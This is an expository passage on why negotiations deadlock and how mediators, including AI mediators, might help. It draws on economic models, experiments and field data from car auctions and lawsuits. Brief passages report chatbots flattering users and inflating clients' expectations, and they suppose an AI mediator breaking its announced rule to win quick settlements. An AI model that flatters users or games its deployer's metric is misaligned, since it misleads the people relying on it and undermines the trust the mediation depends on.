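The simplest way around the limit is for both sides to be certain that a deal would benefit them. If every possible seller would accept $50 and every possible buyer would pay $60, everyone accepts a price of $55 and nobody has to reveal anything. (The strike example is like this, since any wage below $10 would have suited every firm.) A mediator then only has to persuade the parties to use that price. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) shows that when the ranges of possible buyer and seller values are only a little apart, very unequal bargaining power can still prevent worthwhile sales. When they are far apart, it affects only how the gain is divided. An AI with good market data might narrow each side's guesses about the other until the ranges no longer overlap, or barely do.

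An outsider could instead pay the $16.67 per pair. The money goes to the parties, so a court or a government might think it well spent. But in the scheme described earlier, a colluding buyer and seller could report $100 and $0 and split $100 of the mediator's money. Software does not solve this, and a marketplace that runs a mediator is more likely to charge a fee than to pay a subsidy.

AI can help most by checking evidence. The theorem assumes that people can claim any value as easily as their true one, which isn't so if a mediator can check their claims. Checking matters even more when one side knows something that affects what the object is worth to both. Suppose a bicycle is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to its seller, depending on faults that only the seller knows about. It is always worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, so a sale is always worthwhile. But at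 a price of $80, only sellers who value their bicycles at $80 or less will sell. Those bicycles are worth $40 to their sellers on average, and so $60 to the buyer, who refuses. The same happens at every price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no voluntary scheme can produce a sale in an example like this unless the buyer's value is at least twice the seller's.

An AI that could judge the bicycle's condition from photographs and repair records would remove that obstacle. It would help less with a buyer's private enthusiasm or a firm's plans for next year, which leave little evidence to inspect. When one side's value gives some clue to the other's, a mediator can also partly check each report against the other. Ausubel and colleagues cite work showing that this can make full efficiency possible.

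Linking many deals also makes lying less useful. Suppose the same two people negotiate over 100 bicycles, and both know that each side's values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. A mediator could require the reported values to be spread evenly too, so that a seller who exaggerates the value of one bicycle has to understate another's. Software could easily keep such a tally for a manufacturer and a regular supplier, but it would be little use to a union that signs one contract every three years. Adding traders reduces the loss even faster. In the research that Ausubel and colleagues survey, the loss shrinks with the square of the number of traders, so a market with ten times as many buyers and sellers loses roughly a hundredth as much.

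Some exceptions depend on the dispute, not the mediator. Loertscher and Marx find that full efficiency is often possible when two people with equal bargaining power each own part of an asset, as business partners or a divorcing couple may. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) that full efficiency can also be possible when how much people value an object depends on how much money they have.

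### How close real bargaining comes to the limit

The worked case assumes an even spread of values to simplify the calculation, but the spread in a real market may be very different. Larsen estimated the actual spread in American wholesale car auctions and used it to compute the theoretical limit there. If every worthwhile sale of a dealer's car had gone through, the average negotiation would have produced a surplus of between $2,442 and $5,045. The best procedure that the theorem allows would have fallen only $9 to $59 short of that surplus. Actual bargaining fell short by $422 to $1,139, or 17% to 23%. For cars sold by large fleet and leasing companies, the shortfall was 12% to 20%.

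So the theorem explains very little of what these traders lose. Their possible values overlap only a little. The buyer valued the car more than the seller did in 82% to 87% of negotiations over dealers' cars, compared with half of all pairs in the worked case. Most of the worthwhile sales that the best procedure would miss offer little gain. The auction also helps by picking out the keenest buyer before the bargaining starts. Larsen calculated that if sellers bargained with a randomly chosen buyer, they would lose 39% to 45% of the possible gains, again almost entirely for reasons other than the theorem.

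A mediator in this market therefore has at least $377 per negotiation to aim for. Some of that seems achievable, since Larsen and colleagues found that some human mediators close more car deals than others. Larsen also cites laboratory experiments in which bargainers who could talk to each other beat the theoretical limit. As possible explanations, Larsen cites other researchers' suggestions that people care about each other's gains or are poor at imitating someone with a different value. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest of the language models bargaining for themselves left some gains unrealised.

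Larsen suggests several reasons why the car traders fall so far short of the theoretical benchmark. Taking turns to make offers may be a poor procedure, or the traders may have settled into one of the worse ways of using it. The benchmark may also be unrealistic, because it requires everyone, including the procedure's designer, to know how values are spread across the market. An AI could estimate that from past sales, much as Larsen did. But traders would also have to understand that honest reports serve them best, and he notes that such a procedure may look like a black box to them.

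## Deadlock from commitment, misjudgement and anger

Larsen's car traders lost far more than was unavoidable under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, and secret reservation values may not explain all of the excess. Two people who know roughly what a deal is worth to each other can still fail to reach it. One of them may have vowed in public not to give way, or each may expect a judge to side with them. Sometimes they are too angry to let each other gain anything.

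### Demands that a party cannot drop

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer swears not to go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the buyer can make this limit credible by making an enforceable bet with an outsider, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave the buyer worse off than walking away, because the $5,000 forfeit would exceed the gain from buying the house, which would be less than $4,000. A seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell has to accept.

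Public promises can commit a negotiator in the same way as the bet. Schelling describes union officials who want $2 an hour and expect the firm to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the firm can afford $2, and even that negotiators who get much less are incompetent. The officials can then truthfully tell the firm that they would lose their posts if they settled for less.

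The tactic fails when both sides use it. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post. A signed offer binds its author at once, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs an offer of $16,000 while the seller signs one of $19,000, no sale can follow, even though they know many prices would suit them both.

Vincent Crawford explained in 1982 why both sides might risk deadlock. In his model, each side makes a demand and then privately learns how much it would cost to back down. Disagreement can result, and Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) reports that it is always possible when high costs of backing down are unlikely. A simplified example shows why. Two people are dividing $100, and each can either stay flexible or publicly demand $70. A public demand has a 30% chance of being binding, and otherwise the person who made it can drop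 it for free. If only one person is bound, that person gets $70 and the other gets $30. If neither is bound, they split the money equally, and if both are, they get nothing.

Suppose two people are splitting $100, and each can either stay flexible or demand $70. A demand has a 30% chance of becoming binding, in which case the other person accepts $30 unless they are also bound. If neither is bound, they split the money evenly. Against a flexible opponent, demanding $70 yields $56 on average (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50), compared with $50 for staying flexible. Against an opponent who also demands $70, it yields $45.50, compared with $44. So both people make the demand, 9% of their negotiations end in impasse, and each averages $4.50 less than if neither had made it. If demands were binding more than 40% of the time, a person whose opponent demands $70 would do better to stay flexible, because both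 demands would bind too often.

When one side has publicly committed itself to a position, a mediator can't break the deadlock just by learning both sides' reservation values. The mediator has to make backing down less damaging. Schelling notes that a public pledge works only if the public can see both the opening offer and the result, so a mediator can help by getting the parties to talk privately before anyone makes a pledge. After a pledge, the committed side needs an excuse to back down. The settlement might replace part of the wage with benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly figure, or reinterpret a vague principle such as pay in line with productivity. A language model could draft dozens of such formulas, but the union's members would have to accept one as keeping the promise. The committed side may also resist, since an easy way out weakens its position.

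### Being taken for someone who never yields

Few people can bind themselves as firmly as Schelling's buyer, but it can be enough that the other side suspects they might be bound, as *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) shows. In its model, each side has some chance of being obstinate, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. A flexible side can gain by acting obstinate. As soon as one side offers a compromise, the other knows it is flexible and waits for more, so a small concession amounts to surrender. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will give in first.

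Suppose two people are dividing $100 and each demands $60. Each has a 10% chance of being obstinate, and a week's delay takes 10% off whatever they eventually receive. A flexible person can concede now and get $40. Waiting another week costs about $4 and brings an extra $20 if the opponent gives in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the opponent gives in at a rate of at least 20% a week. If the rate were higher, nobody would concede, and if it were lower, flexible people would concede at once. In equilibrium it is therefore exactly 20%. Levin (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the general formula, which for two identical sides is

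*λ* = *r*(1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1),

where *λ* is the rate of concession, *a* the share each side demands and *r* the rate at which delay eats into the money.

Only flexible people concede, so the longer an opponent holds out, the more likely they are to be obstinate. That probability rises from 10% at the start to 27% after five weeks, about 50% after eight, and 100% after eleven and a half, when every flexible person has given in. The 1% of pairs in which both people are obstinate never agree.

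A flexible person who waits has an expected payoff of $40, the same as from surrendering on the first day. Across all pairs, about $20 of every $100 is lost, $1 through impasse and the rest through delay. The table shows results for different demands, with everything else kept the same.

| Each side demands | Weekly rate of concession | Half of pairs have agreed after | Last concession | Flexible person's average payoff |
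|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | 45% | 0.8 weeks | 5 weeks | $45 |
| $60 | 20% | 1.7 weeks | 12 weeks | $40 |
| $80 | 3% | 10 weeks | 69 weeks | $20 |

How far this explains real deadlocks depends on how common obstinate people are. Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as obstinate people become very rare, provided that bargainers can choose among many demands to imitate, because moderate demands then win. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in the survey *Reputational Bargaining*, describe an exception in which both sides expect news that will change the cost of delay, such as an election result. They may then hold out until it arrives, even when hardly anyone is obstinate. Good alternatives to a deal can have the opposite effect, because posing as obstinate gains nothing if each side would leave as soon as it believed the other was obstinate.

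People imitate obstinate opponents in the laboratory. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had participants bargain with either another participant or a computer that never changed its demand, without knowing which. They made the computer's demand more often than a comparison group who knew they faced people. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. In a later experiment that let people walk away for a fixed payment, fewer copied the computer, but they walked away so often that the bargaining was no more efficient.

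To break a war of attrition, a mediator must let a flexible person compromise without looking weak. John Dunlop, a mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, described the usual method. The mediator privately asks each side whether it would accept a certain package, and announces the package only if both say yes. Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, found that in Abreu and Gul's setting this method fails if the mediator follows it perfectly. If you say yes to $50 and hear nothing, you know that the other side refused and is probably obstinate, so you are readier to give up. A flexible opponent who foresees this does better to refuse the $50 and wait for you to give up.

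Fanning proposes that the mediator sometimes withhold a deal that both sides have accepted. The mediator's silence is then weaker evidence that the other side is obstinate, and accepting becomes safer. Software could follow this rule exactly, but if its deployer rewarded it for quick settlements, it would have a reason to break the rule. Fanning cites work by Deepal Basak showing that reliable information about who is obstinate removes delay when at least one side is flexible, while moderately reliable information can leave both sides worse off. An AI that shared uncertain guesses about who was bluffing could therefore do harm.

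### Misjudging what is fair

People who have read the same evidence tend to interpret it in their own favour. In a 1979 experiment, David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people what a worker should earn for ten hours if another had earned $25 for seven. The average answer was $35.24 from people who had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when the other person had worked them.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested how this bias affects settlements. They assigned 98 business students to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Each pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and then had 30 minutes to settle. They made sealed offers every five minutes, and each student lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never settled, the plaintiff received what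 a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, which was $30,560. The students did not know this figure, but they guessed it before bargaining. A close guess earned a reward, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

Wrong guesses about the award can eliminate the bargaining range. A plaintiff who expects an award of *A* and further legal fees of *c* will accept no less than *A* − *c*, and a defendant who expects an award of *B* and the same fees will pay no more than *B* + *c*. They can settle only if *A* − *B* is less than 2*c*. Among the 26 pairs who bargained without help, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average. Near the end of the half hour, settling could save the two sides at most $20,000 in total, so a pair with the average gap had no figure that both would accept. Nine of the 26 pairs (35%) failed to settle.

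The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses were only $4,676 apart, and one pair (4%) failed to settle. The exercise also halved the average legal bill, from $27,308 to $13,478, so it reduced delay as well as impasse. Its instructions warned students that judges often disappoint people, but the warning alone probably does not explain these results. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias changed neither their guesses nor their settlement rate. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

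*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review, traces the bias to selective reading. In one experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle when students knew their roles before reading the evidence, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Real litigants, like the first group, know their side from the start. The exact rates are not reliable, because the experiments used students and a single invented case, and only ten pairs in the 1997 study failed to settle. But the review also found the bias in bargaining between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

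A mediator would therefore have to change what each side expects to happen if talks fail. Lecturing people about bias is unlikely to work, but asking them to argue against their own case might. This is best done in a private meeting, since people are reluctant to list their weaknesses in front of an opponent.

### When each side has its own AI adviser

Lawyers report that AI often makes clients overconfident, although any chatbot can list the weaknesses in a client's case if asked. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, supplies irrelevant or inaccurate case law and leads clients to second-guess their lawyers, making cases harder to resolve. Patrick McEuen of an Ohio law firm describes clients who expect the outcome AI predicted even when their lawyers advise otherwise, according to Robert (2026),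 in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*. Samanth Kompa, an employment lawyer in Ontario, has had clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims because of what AI told them.

*Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) reports a survey by the legal software company Clio in which nearly one in four American adults had asked AI a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. But lawyers' complaints are weak evidence that settlements have become rarer, because lawyers compete with chatbots for their clients' trust and difficult clients are easy to remember.

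AI advice can cause deadlock in the way the lawyers describe only if it pushes each client's forecast in that client's favour. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) put 60 questions on Indian contract law to three chatbots, and the share of answers that were wrong but sounded nearly certain ranged from 6.7% for ChatGPT to 31.7% for Meta AI. But mistakes alone would not bias forecasts towards each client, because random errors lower hopes as often as they raise them. The bias would have to come from chatbots flattering their users.

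In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. ChatGPT was the more flattering adviser, endorsing the person's intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly (£25.80 with ChatGPT, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no discussion). This counts somewhat against the lawyers' account, but people deciding on a gift already know their own wishes, while a litigant is asking for a prediction and may have no other prediction to go on.

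More people are going to court without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds that the share of American federal civil cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that between 2019 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions, cases with a self-represented party rose by 62%, while cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3%. Cohen-Sasson also used writing style to identify complaints that people had probably drafted with AI. Courts dismissed 61.1% of those, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may encourage people to bring weak claims, or people with weak claims may turn to AI because no lawyer will take them. These figures don't show whether the plaintiffs refused reasonable offers.

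Repeating the motorcycle experiment with a chatbot for one side, both sides or neither would test the claim directly. Until then, it is plausible but unproven. If it is right, a mediator has to deal with parties who each have a confident forecast instead of only hope. The mediator could have both parties give the same model the same neutral description of the case and ask it for the best arguments on each side.

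### Distrusting the other side's proposals

In the 1980s the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Among those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The share was 80% among those told it came from independent analysts and 44% among those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross called this reactive devaluation, meaning that people value a proposal less because their opponent made it.

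Some suspicion of an opponent's offer is reasonable. If the seller of a used bicycle suddenly agrees to $45, the buyer may wonder whether something is wrong with it. But if people like any offer less once their opponent makes it, a fair settlement can fail simply because one side suggested it. A mediator can avoid this by making the proposal in its own name and not revealing whose idea it was. In the arms study, attributing the proposal to Gorbachev lowered support by 46 percentage points, and attributing it to a neutral source recovered 36 of them. An AI mediator would get this benefit only if both sides believed it was neutral.

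Devaluation comes easily to people who believe that whatever helps the other side must hurt them. Thompson and Hrebec reviewed experiments with more than 5,000 participants. About half the time, people failed to notice an interest they shared with the other side, and about a fifth of the time they settled on terms that both sides liked less than another option. Most participants reached agreement, so the belief more often leads people to lose part of the surplus than the whole deal.

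A deal can also fail when the main issue is indivisible. Schelling gives the example of two neighbours who would each like their children to have a scout troop. Running the troop takes one person ten hours a week and can't be shared. Each neighbour values the troop at only eight hours a week, so neither will volunteer. But if one runs the troop and the other does five hours of gardening in return, each comes out three hours ahead. In such cases, a mediator has to bring more issues into the negotiation and find out from each side separately which ones matter most to it.

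### How anger ends talks

Anger changes what people want from a negotiation. In the bicycle example, the seller would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay up to $100. Suppose the buyer is angry enough that every dollar the seller gains feels like a loss of 50 cents. The buyer will then pay at most $80, because at that price the buyer's $20 gain is offset by annoyance at the seller's $40 gain. The bargaining range shrinks to $40–$80. As long as the seller stays calm, both will still accept some price just above $40, however angry the buyer becomes.

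If the seller becomes angry too, the range shrinks from both ends and can close. If each would give up 50 cents to deny the other a dollar, only prices between $60 and $80 remain. If each would give up a dollar, only $70 remains, and beyond that no price is acceptable to both, even though a trade would still gain them $60 in total. In general, if the buyer would give up *j* dollars to deny the seller one, and the seller would give up *k* dollars to deny the buyer one, some price is acceptable to both only while *j* × *k* is no more than 1.

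In a 2004 study of eBay disputes that had gone to online mediation, Raymond Friedman and colleagues found that complaints expressing anger were less likely to end in a settlement, partly because they provoked angry replies. Anger made settlement more likely when the recipient was vulnerable, for instance a seller with a poor reputation. In those cases anger works much like a commitment, as in Schelling's example of a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

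In this simple model, calming one person can be enough. If each counts every dollar the other gains as a $1.50 loss, no price works. If the mediator gets the seller's figure down to 50 cents, any price from $60 to $64 works. A pause may be enough to calm two individuals, but the Canadian cooling-off periods had no measurable effect in preventing strikes, where organisations make the decisions. A mediator who carries messages between the parties can also pass on a complaint without the insult, which gives the other side less to be angry about. Hale and Gratch designed their AI mediator partly to keep tempers down.

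## What a third party without power can change

Calming an angry seller is useful, but many deadlocks involve people who are perfectly calm. A mediator in such a dispute has no money to offer, can't force anyone to accept a proposal, and usually knows less about each side than that side knows about itself. The argument that it can still help has three premises:

1. Each party tells the mediator something that it hides from its opponent.
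2. The mediator bases a proposal on what it has heard, but the proposal reveals only part of it.
3. Because of what the proposal reveals and what it leaves in doubt, each party expects to do at least as well by accepting as by refusing.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) turned this argument into a model of two sides that may go to war over something they could divide. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) ran the model as an experiment, and its figures make a convenient example.

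### A proposal that leaves room for doubt

Two sides are dividing $100, and a fight would use up $30 of it. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Equal opponents split the remaining $70, while a strong side takes all of it from a weak one. A strong side therefore expects $52.50 from a fight (the average of $70 and $35) and turns down an even split of $50, which a weak side would accept.

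The two sides can't solve this by asking each other how strong they are, because a weak side would claim to be strong. Instead, each reports its strength privately to a mediator, who has announced the following rule.

| Reports to the mediator | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes $50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes $70 for the strong side and $30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise $50 each |
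| Both strong | Proposes $50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise quits, and they fight |

A weak side that tells the truth gets $50 from a weak opponent and $37.50 on average from a strong one, or $43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it averages $62.50 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets $50 half the time and nothing the other half, when the mediator quits. Lying therefore also averages $43.75, so the weak side has no reason to do it.

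A strong side that receives a proposal of $50 can't tell which kind of opponent it faces. Of every seven such proposals, three involve a weak opponent and four a strong one, so fighting would bring it an average of (3 × 70 + 4 × 35)/7 = $50, and it has no reason to refuse. The two sides fight only when both are strong and the mediator quits, which happens one time in eight.

If the sides announced their strength to each other, a strong side would always know when its opponent was weak, and would insist on $70. A weak side would then gain more by pretending to be strong, so two sides that both claimed to be strong would have to fight four times in five to deter such lies. The chance of peace would fall from 87.5% to 80%.

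An arbitrator could do no better than the mediator. The best arbitrator gives a strong side $62.50 against a weak one every time. A mediator can't propose $62.50, because a strong side that knew its opponent was weak would rather fight for $70. But the mediator's mixture of $70 and $50 also averages $62.50, so each side expects the same from mediation as from arbitration.

### Why tell the mediator the truth?

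One objection to mediation without power is that a party with a reason to lie to its opponent has the same reason to lie to a mediator who might talk to that opponent. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) formalizes this objection. In a version of its example, countries A and B dispute territory worth 100. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A would have a 40% chance of winning, and war would cost it 10. War would cost B either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only B knows which.

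If B would lose 10 in a war, it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and if it would lose 50, it expects 60 − 50 = 10. A can keep 50, which B will always accept, or try to keep 90, which B will accept only if it would lose 50 in a war. Trying to keep 90 gets A 90 half the time and a war worth 30 the other half, for an average of 60. That is more than 50, so A tries it, and half the time there is a war.

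A mediator could ask B what war would cost it. If the mediator passes the answer on to A, a B with high costs will claim low ones, because that raises its share from 10 to 50. If the mediator doesn't pass it on, A learns nothing and still demands 90.

A mediator might instead pass on the answer only sometimes, or choose its advice at random. Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers these cases too. If settlements are voluntary and each party's private information is about its own cost of fighting, a mediator cannot help the parties reach any outcome that they couldn't reach by talking directly.

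The proof replaces the mediator with a conversation between the parties. At the same moment, each party announces its costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. As long as one of them chose at random, the other can't steer the result, so it can replace any random choice the mediator would have made. If either party departs from the action this number selects, both reject the settlement and fight.

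The theorem doesn't apply to Hörner and colleagues' model because the private information in it is about strength. B's costs don't affect what A would get from a war, so hiding them can't make war less attractive to A, but hiding B's strength can. In the $100 dispute, a strong side that knew its opponent was weak would expect $70 from a fight, and the mediator's silence lowers that to $50.

The reply holds only under certain conditions. The mediator must meet the parties separately, keep what it hears confidential, and be willing to quit when both sides report that they are strong, even though both would have accepted $50. A mediator whose employer judges it by how many settlements it reaches would be tempted to propose the $50 anyway, and once weak sides expected that, they would all claim to be strong. The share of strong sides must also be moderate, between 40% and 57% in this example.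 Above that range, even strong sides accept an even split without help. Below it, the mediator does no better than truthful direct talks with a coin toss both sides can see.

Lawsuits fit these conditions better than strikes do, because the strength of the plaintiff's case affects what both parties can expect from a trial. In the strike example, the workers earn nothing during a strike, however much an hour of their work is worth to the firm. Strikes are therefore closer to Fey and Ramsay's case.

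Fey and Ramsay also allow for a mediator with its own source of information. In 1990 the American envoy Robert Gates showed Indian and Pakistani leaders findings from US intelligence and war games suggesting that neither country would gain from a war. The leaders could not have got these findings from each other. The parties still have to believe such a mediator, and they may not believe one that wants peace above all else, which is why some bias can help.

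People often enter a dispute unsure what a settlement is worth to them, and a mediator can also help them find out. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, letting each discover its value gradually and proposing terms along the way. They show that this can always lead to an efficient settlement, while a single round of mediation can't. The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit doesn't apply because it assumes that both parties know their values from the start.

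### What happened in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the mediator's rule on 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. The participants played the $100 dispute by talking directly to each other, by communicating through a computer that followed the optimal rule, and by communicating through another participant who acted as mediator. The computer's rule stayed on a screen that everyone could see.

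Confidentiality made people more honest. When each side was equally likely to be strong or weak, weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time to their opponent and 57% of the time to the computer. But players avoided a fight about as often with the computer (55%) as when they talked directly (57%), although in theory the computer could have reached 87.5%. With untrained human mediators, they avoided one 50% of the time.

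The computer failed partly because many weak players still lied, and partly because strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the $50 proposals. When weak sides are honest, the rule makes fighting worth exactly $50 to a strong side, so even a little lying makes fighting worth more than accepting. If one weak side in ten lies, a fight is worth $50.28, and if every strong side acted on that 28-cent difference, the peace rate would fall to about 53%. In the experiment, many strong players accepted $50 anyway, perhaps because they disliked risk.

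When a third of players were strong, the optimal rule didn't need to hide any information, and the computer mediator still did no better than direct talks (46% peace against 49%). Designers of AI mediators might do better to choose a rule that still works when some players lie, even if its theoretical peace rate is a few points lower. In the version with equal numbers of strong and weak players, a rule that hides nothing would in theory produce peace 80% of the time, and a small amount of lying wouldn't make honest players refuse its proposals.

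### Filters and escrows

The mediator John Dunlop described announcing a package only if both sides have privately accepted it, which limits what each side reveals to the other. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Mediation in Bargaining*, an earlier version of their study of used-car mediators, give a real example. A seller told the mediator that $3,200 was acceptable. The mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600. The buyer refused and said $3,200 was the limit, and the mediator then told each of them that the other had agreed to $3,200. The buyer did not learn that the seller would accept $3,200 until after naming the same price. The lie about $3,600 also let both feel that they had set the price, but a buyer who came to expect such lies would stop believing the mediator.

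Gertner and Miller (1994), in *Settlement Escrows*, proposed a filter for lawsuits that a court clerk could run. The plaintiff and the defendant can each send the clerk a sealed figure. If the defendant offers at least what the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement halfway between. An offer of $40,000 and a demand of $30,000 would settle the case at $35,000. If the figures don't cross, the clerk says nothing, not even whether anyone sent one. (Computer programs for blind bidding work in a similar way.)

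Litigants often avoid making the first reasonable offer because the other side would take it as a sign of a weak case. A plaintiff who openly asked for $30,000 might get a counteroffer of $15,000. With an escrow, the defendant doesn't learn that the plaintiff would accept $30,000 unless the two figures cross, and by then the case has settled. If they don't cross, the clerk says nothing, and a defendant who sent no figure or a hopelessly low one can't infer anything from that.

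The escrow also protects litigants from other consequences of making a reasonable offer. A defendant who openly offers a large sum may encourage the plaintiff to search harder for evidence, and the offer may become the starting point for later haggling. With the escrow, litigants can keep making aggressive offers in public while sending the clerk a realistic one.

An escrow still reveals some information. A defendant who submits a reasonable offer and hears nothing will conclude that the plaintiff's case is strong, and may then raise the offer. A plaintiff with a weak case who foresees this has a reason to stay out of the escrow, so that the defendant thinks the case is strong. Gertner and Miller therefore say only that an escrow reduces the problem. They also expect little benefit when the two sides openly disagree about the likely verdict, because neither side then has anything to hide.

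The escrow uses the same averaging rule as the sealed offers that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed, but the parties can keep negotiating if it fails, so nobody has to give up a gain that both can see. In *Settlement escrows* (2004), a laboratory experiment based on Gertner and Miller's model, significantly more cases settled when bargainers with private information had an escrow than when they didn't.

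### A wage that would have prevented the strike

In the earlier strike example, an hour's work is worth between $10 and $20 to the firm, and only the firm knows how much. The union first asks for $7.99 an hour, and firms that value the work at less than $15.98 refuse and face a strike. The union averages $6.43 an hour. Suppose a mediator instead proposed one wage for every firm, effective immediately.

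The union gains on average if the wage is above $6.43. A firm worth *v* makes *v* − *w* an hour at a wage *w* without a strike. By striking, a firm worth less than $15.98 makes *v*²/31.96, so it prefers the wage if

*w* < *v* − *v*²/31.96.

The right side rises with *v* over this range, so the poorest firm has the lowest limit, at 10 − 100/31.96 = $6.87. Firms worth more than $15.98 already pay $7.99, so they gain from any lower wage. Every wage between $6.43 and $6.87 is therefore better for the union on average and for every type of firm. At $6.60 there would be no strikes, and firms would earn an average of $8.40 an hour instead of $7.23. Such a range would exist even without the example's exaggerated uncertainty. If the union knew the firm's value to within 7% of $15, the range would run from about $7.24 to $7.48.

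The union could propose $6.60 itself, but in Cramton and Tracy's model a firm can refuse and then prove that it is poor by waiting. If the union opens by demanding $6.60, firms worth less than $13.20 do better by refusing.

| Value of an hour's work | Firm's gain in the original example | Gain from paying $6.60 at once | Best gain from refusing $6.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3.13 | $3.40 | $3.79 |
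| $12 | $4.51 | $5.40 | $5.45 |
| $14 | $6.13 | $7.40 | $7.40 |
| $18 | $10.01 | $11.40 | $11.40 |

A $10 firm would wait through 24% of the contract and then pay $5. With the poorest firms refusing, the union would average $6.13, less than it gets by asking for $7.99. If a mediator made the same proposal and the union treated a refusal the same way, the union would do better to turn the mediator down.

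Whether a firm gains by refusing $6.60 depends on how the union interprets the refusal. If the union inferred nothing about the firm, it would go back to asking for $7.99, and no firm would gain by refusing. If it took the refusal as proof that the firm was worth only $10, it would settle for $5, and every firm would refuse. The union would naturally suspect that a firm that refuses is worth $10. Accepting $6.60 improves on the original example by only 27 cents for a $10 firm, compared with $1.39 for an $18 firm, so the $10 firm has the least to lose by refusing.

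Binding consent in advance solves this if the firm gives it early enough. If the previous contract had said that a mediator would set the next wage, the firm would have signed before learning *v*, so its signature would reveal nothing. It would also have judged the arrangement by its average payoff across the possible values of *v*. On that basis it would accept any wage up to $7.77, although a firm that turned out to be worth $10 would regret a wage that high. But if the mediator asks for consent when the talks begin, the firm already knows *v*, and declining reveals the same thing as refusing the wage. A third party whose wage binds both sides is also effectively an arbitrator.

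If a mediator hides refusals by announcing only deals, a union that said yes to $6.60 and hears nothing knows that the firm said no. Fanning found this problem in wars of attrition, and an escrow would have it too. Fanning's remedy, a mediator who sometimes suppresses a deal that both sides have accepted, can also help here.

Suppose the mediator suppresses one agreed deal in ten, and the two sides then bargain as they would have without a mediator. If every firm accepts $6.60, the mediator is silent only when it has suppressed a deal. The union therefore learns nothing about the firm from the silence and asks for $7.99, so a firm that refuses ends up worse off than one that accepts. This avoids nine strikes in ten.

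The same rule also permits a worse outcome. If the union expects poor firms to refuse, silence will usually mean the firm refused, so the union will respond by lowering its demand, which makes refusing the better choice for poor firms. In this example, that outcome disappears only if the mediator suppresses at least 37% of agreed deals, which loses more than a third of the benefit. With less suppression, the mediator's success depends on what the union and the firm expect of each other. A mediator with a record of settlements might influence those expectations. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a mediator can't create new outcomes.

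### How much human mediators achieve

The best field evidence comes from the car auctions, where Larsen and colleagues studied 80,285 negotiations handled by 120 mediators at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010. Cases went to mediators almost at random, especially for dealers' cars, so differences in results probably reflect the mediators and not the cars. The gap in closing rates between high- and low-performing mediators was wider than chance alone would explain, but the choice of mediator had no significant effect on the price.

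Better mediators made agreement more likely in each round, and their negotiations were slightly less likely to go on to another. They did particularly well where a sale looked unlikely. Each extra year of experience was associated with an 8% higher chance of a sale. Female mediators closed as many deals as men, but did so faster and at prices better for buyers.

These comparisons show that a mediator's skill matters, but they can't show how many sales would have happened without a mediator, because every negotiation in the data had one. A poor mediator may be worse than none, as untrained mediators seem to have been in Casella and colleagues' experiment.

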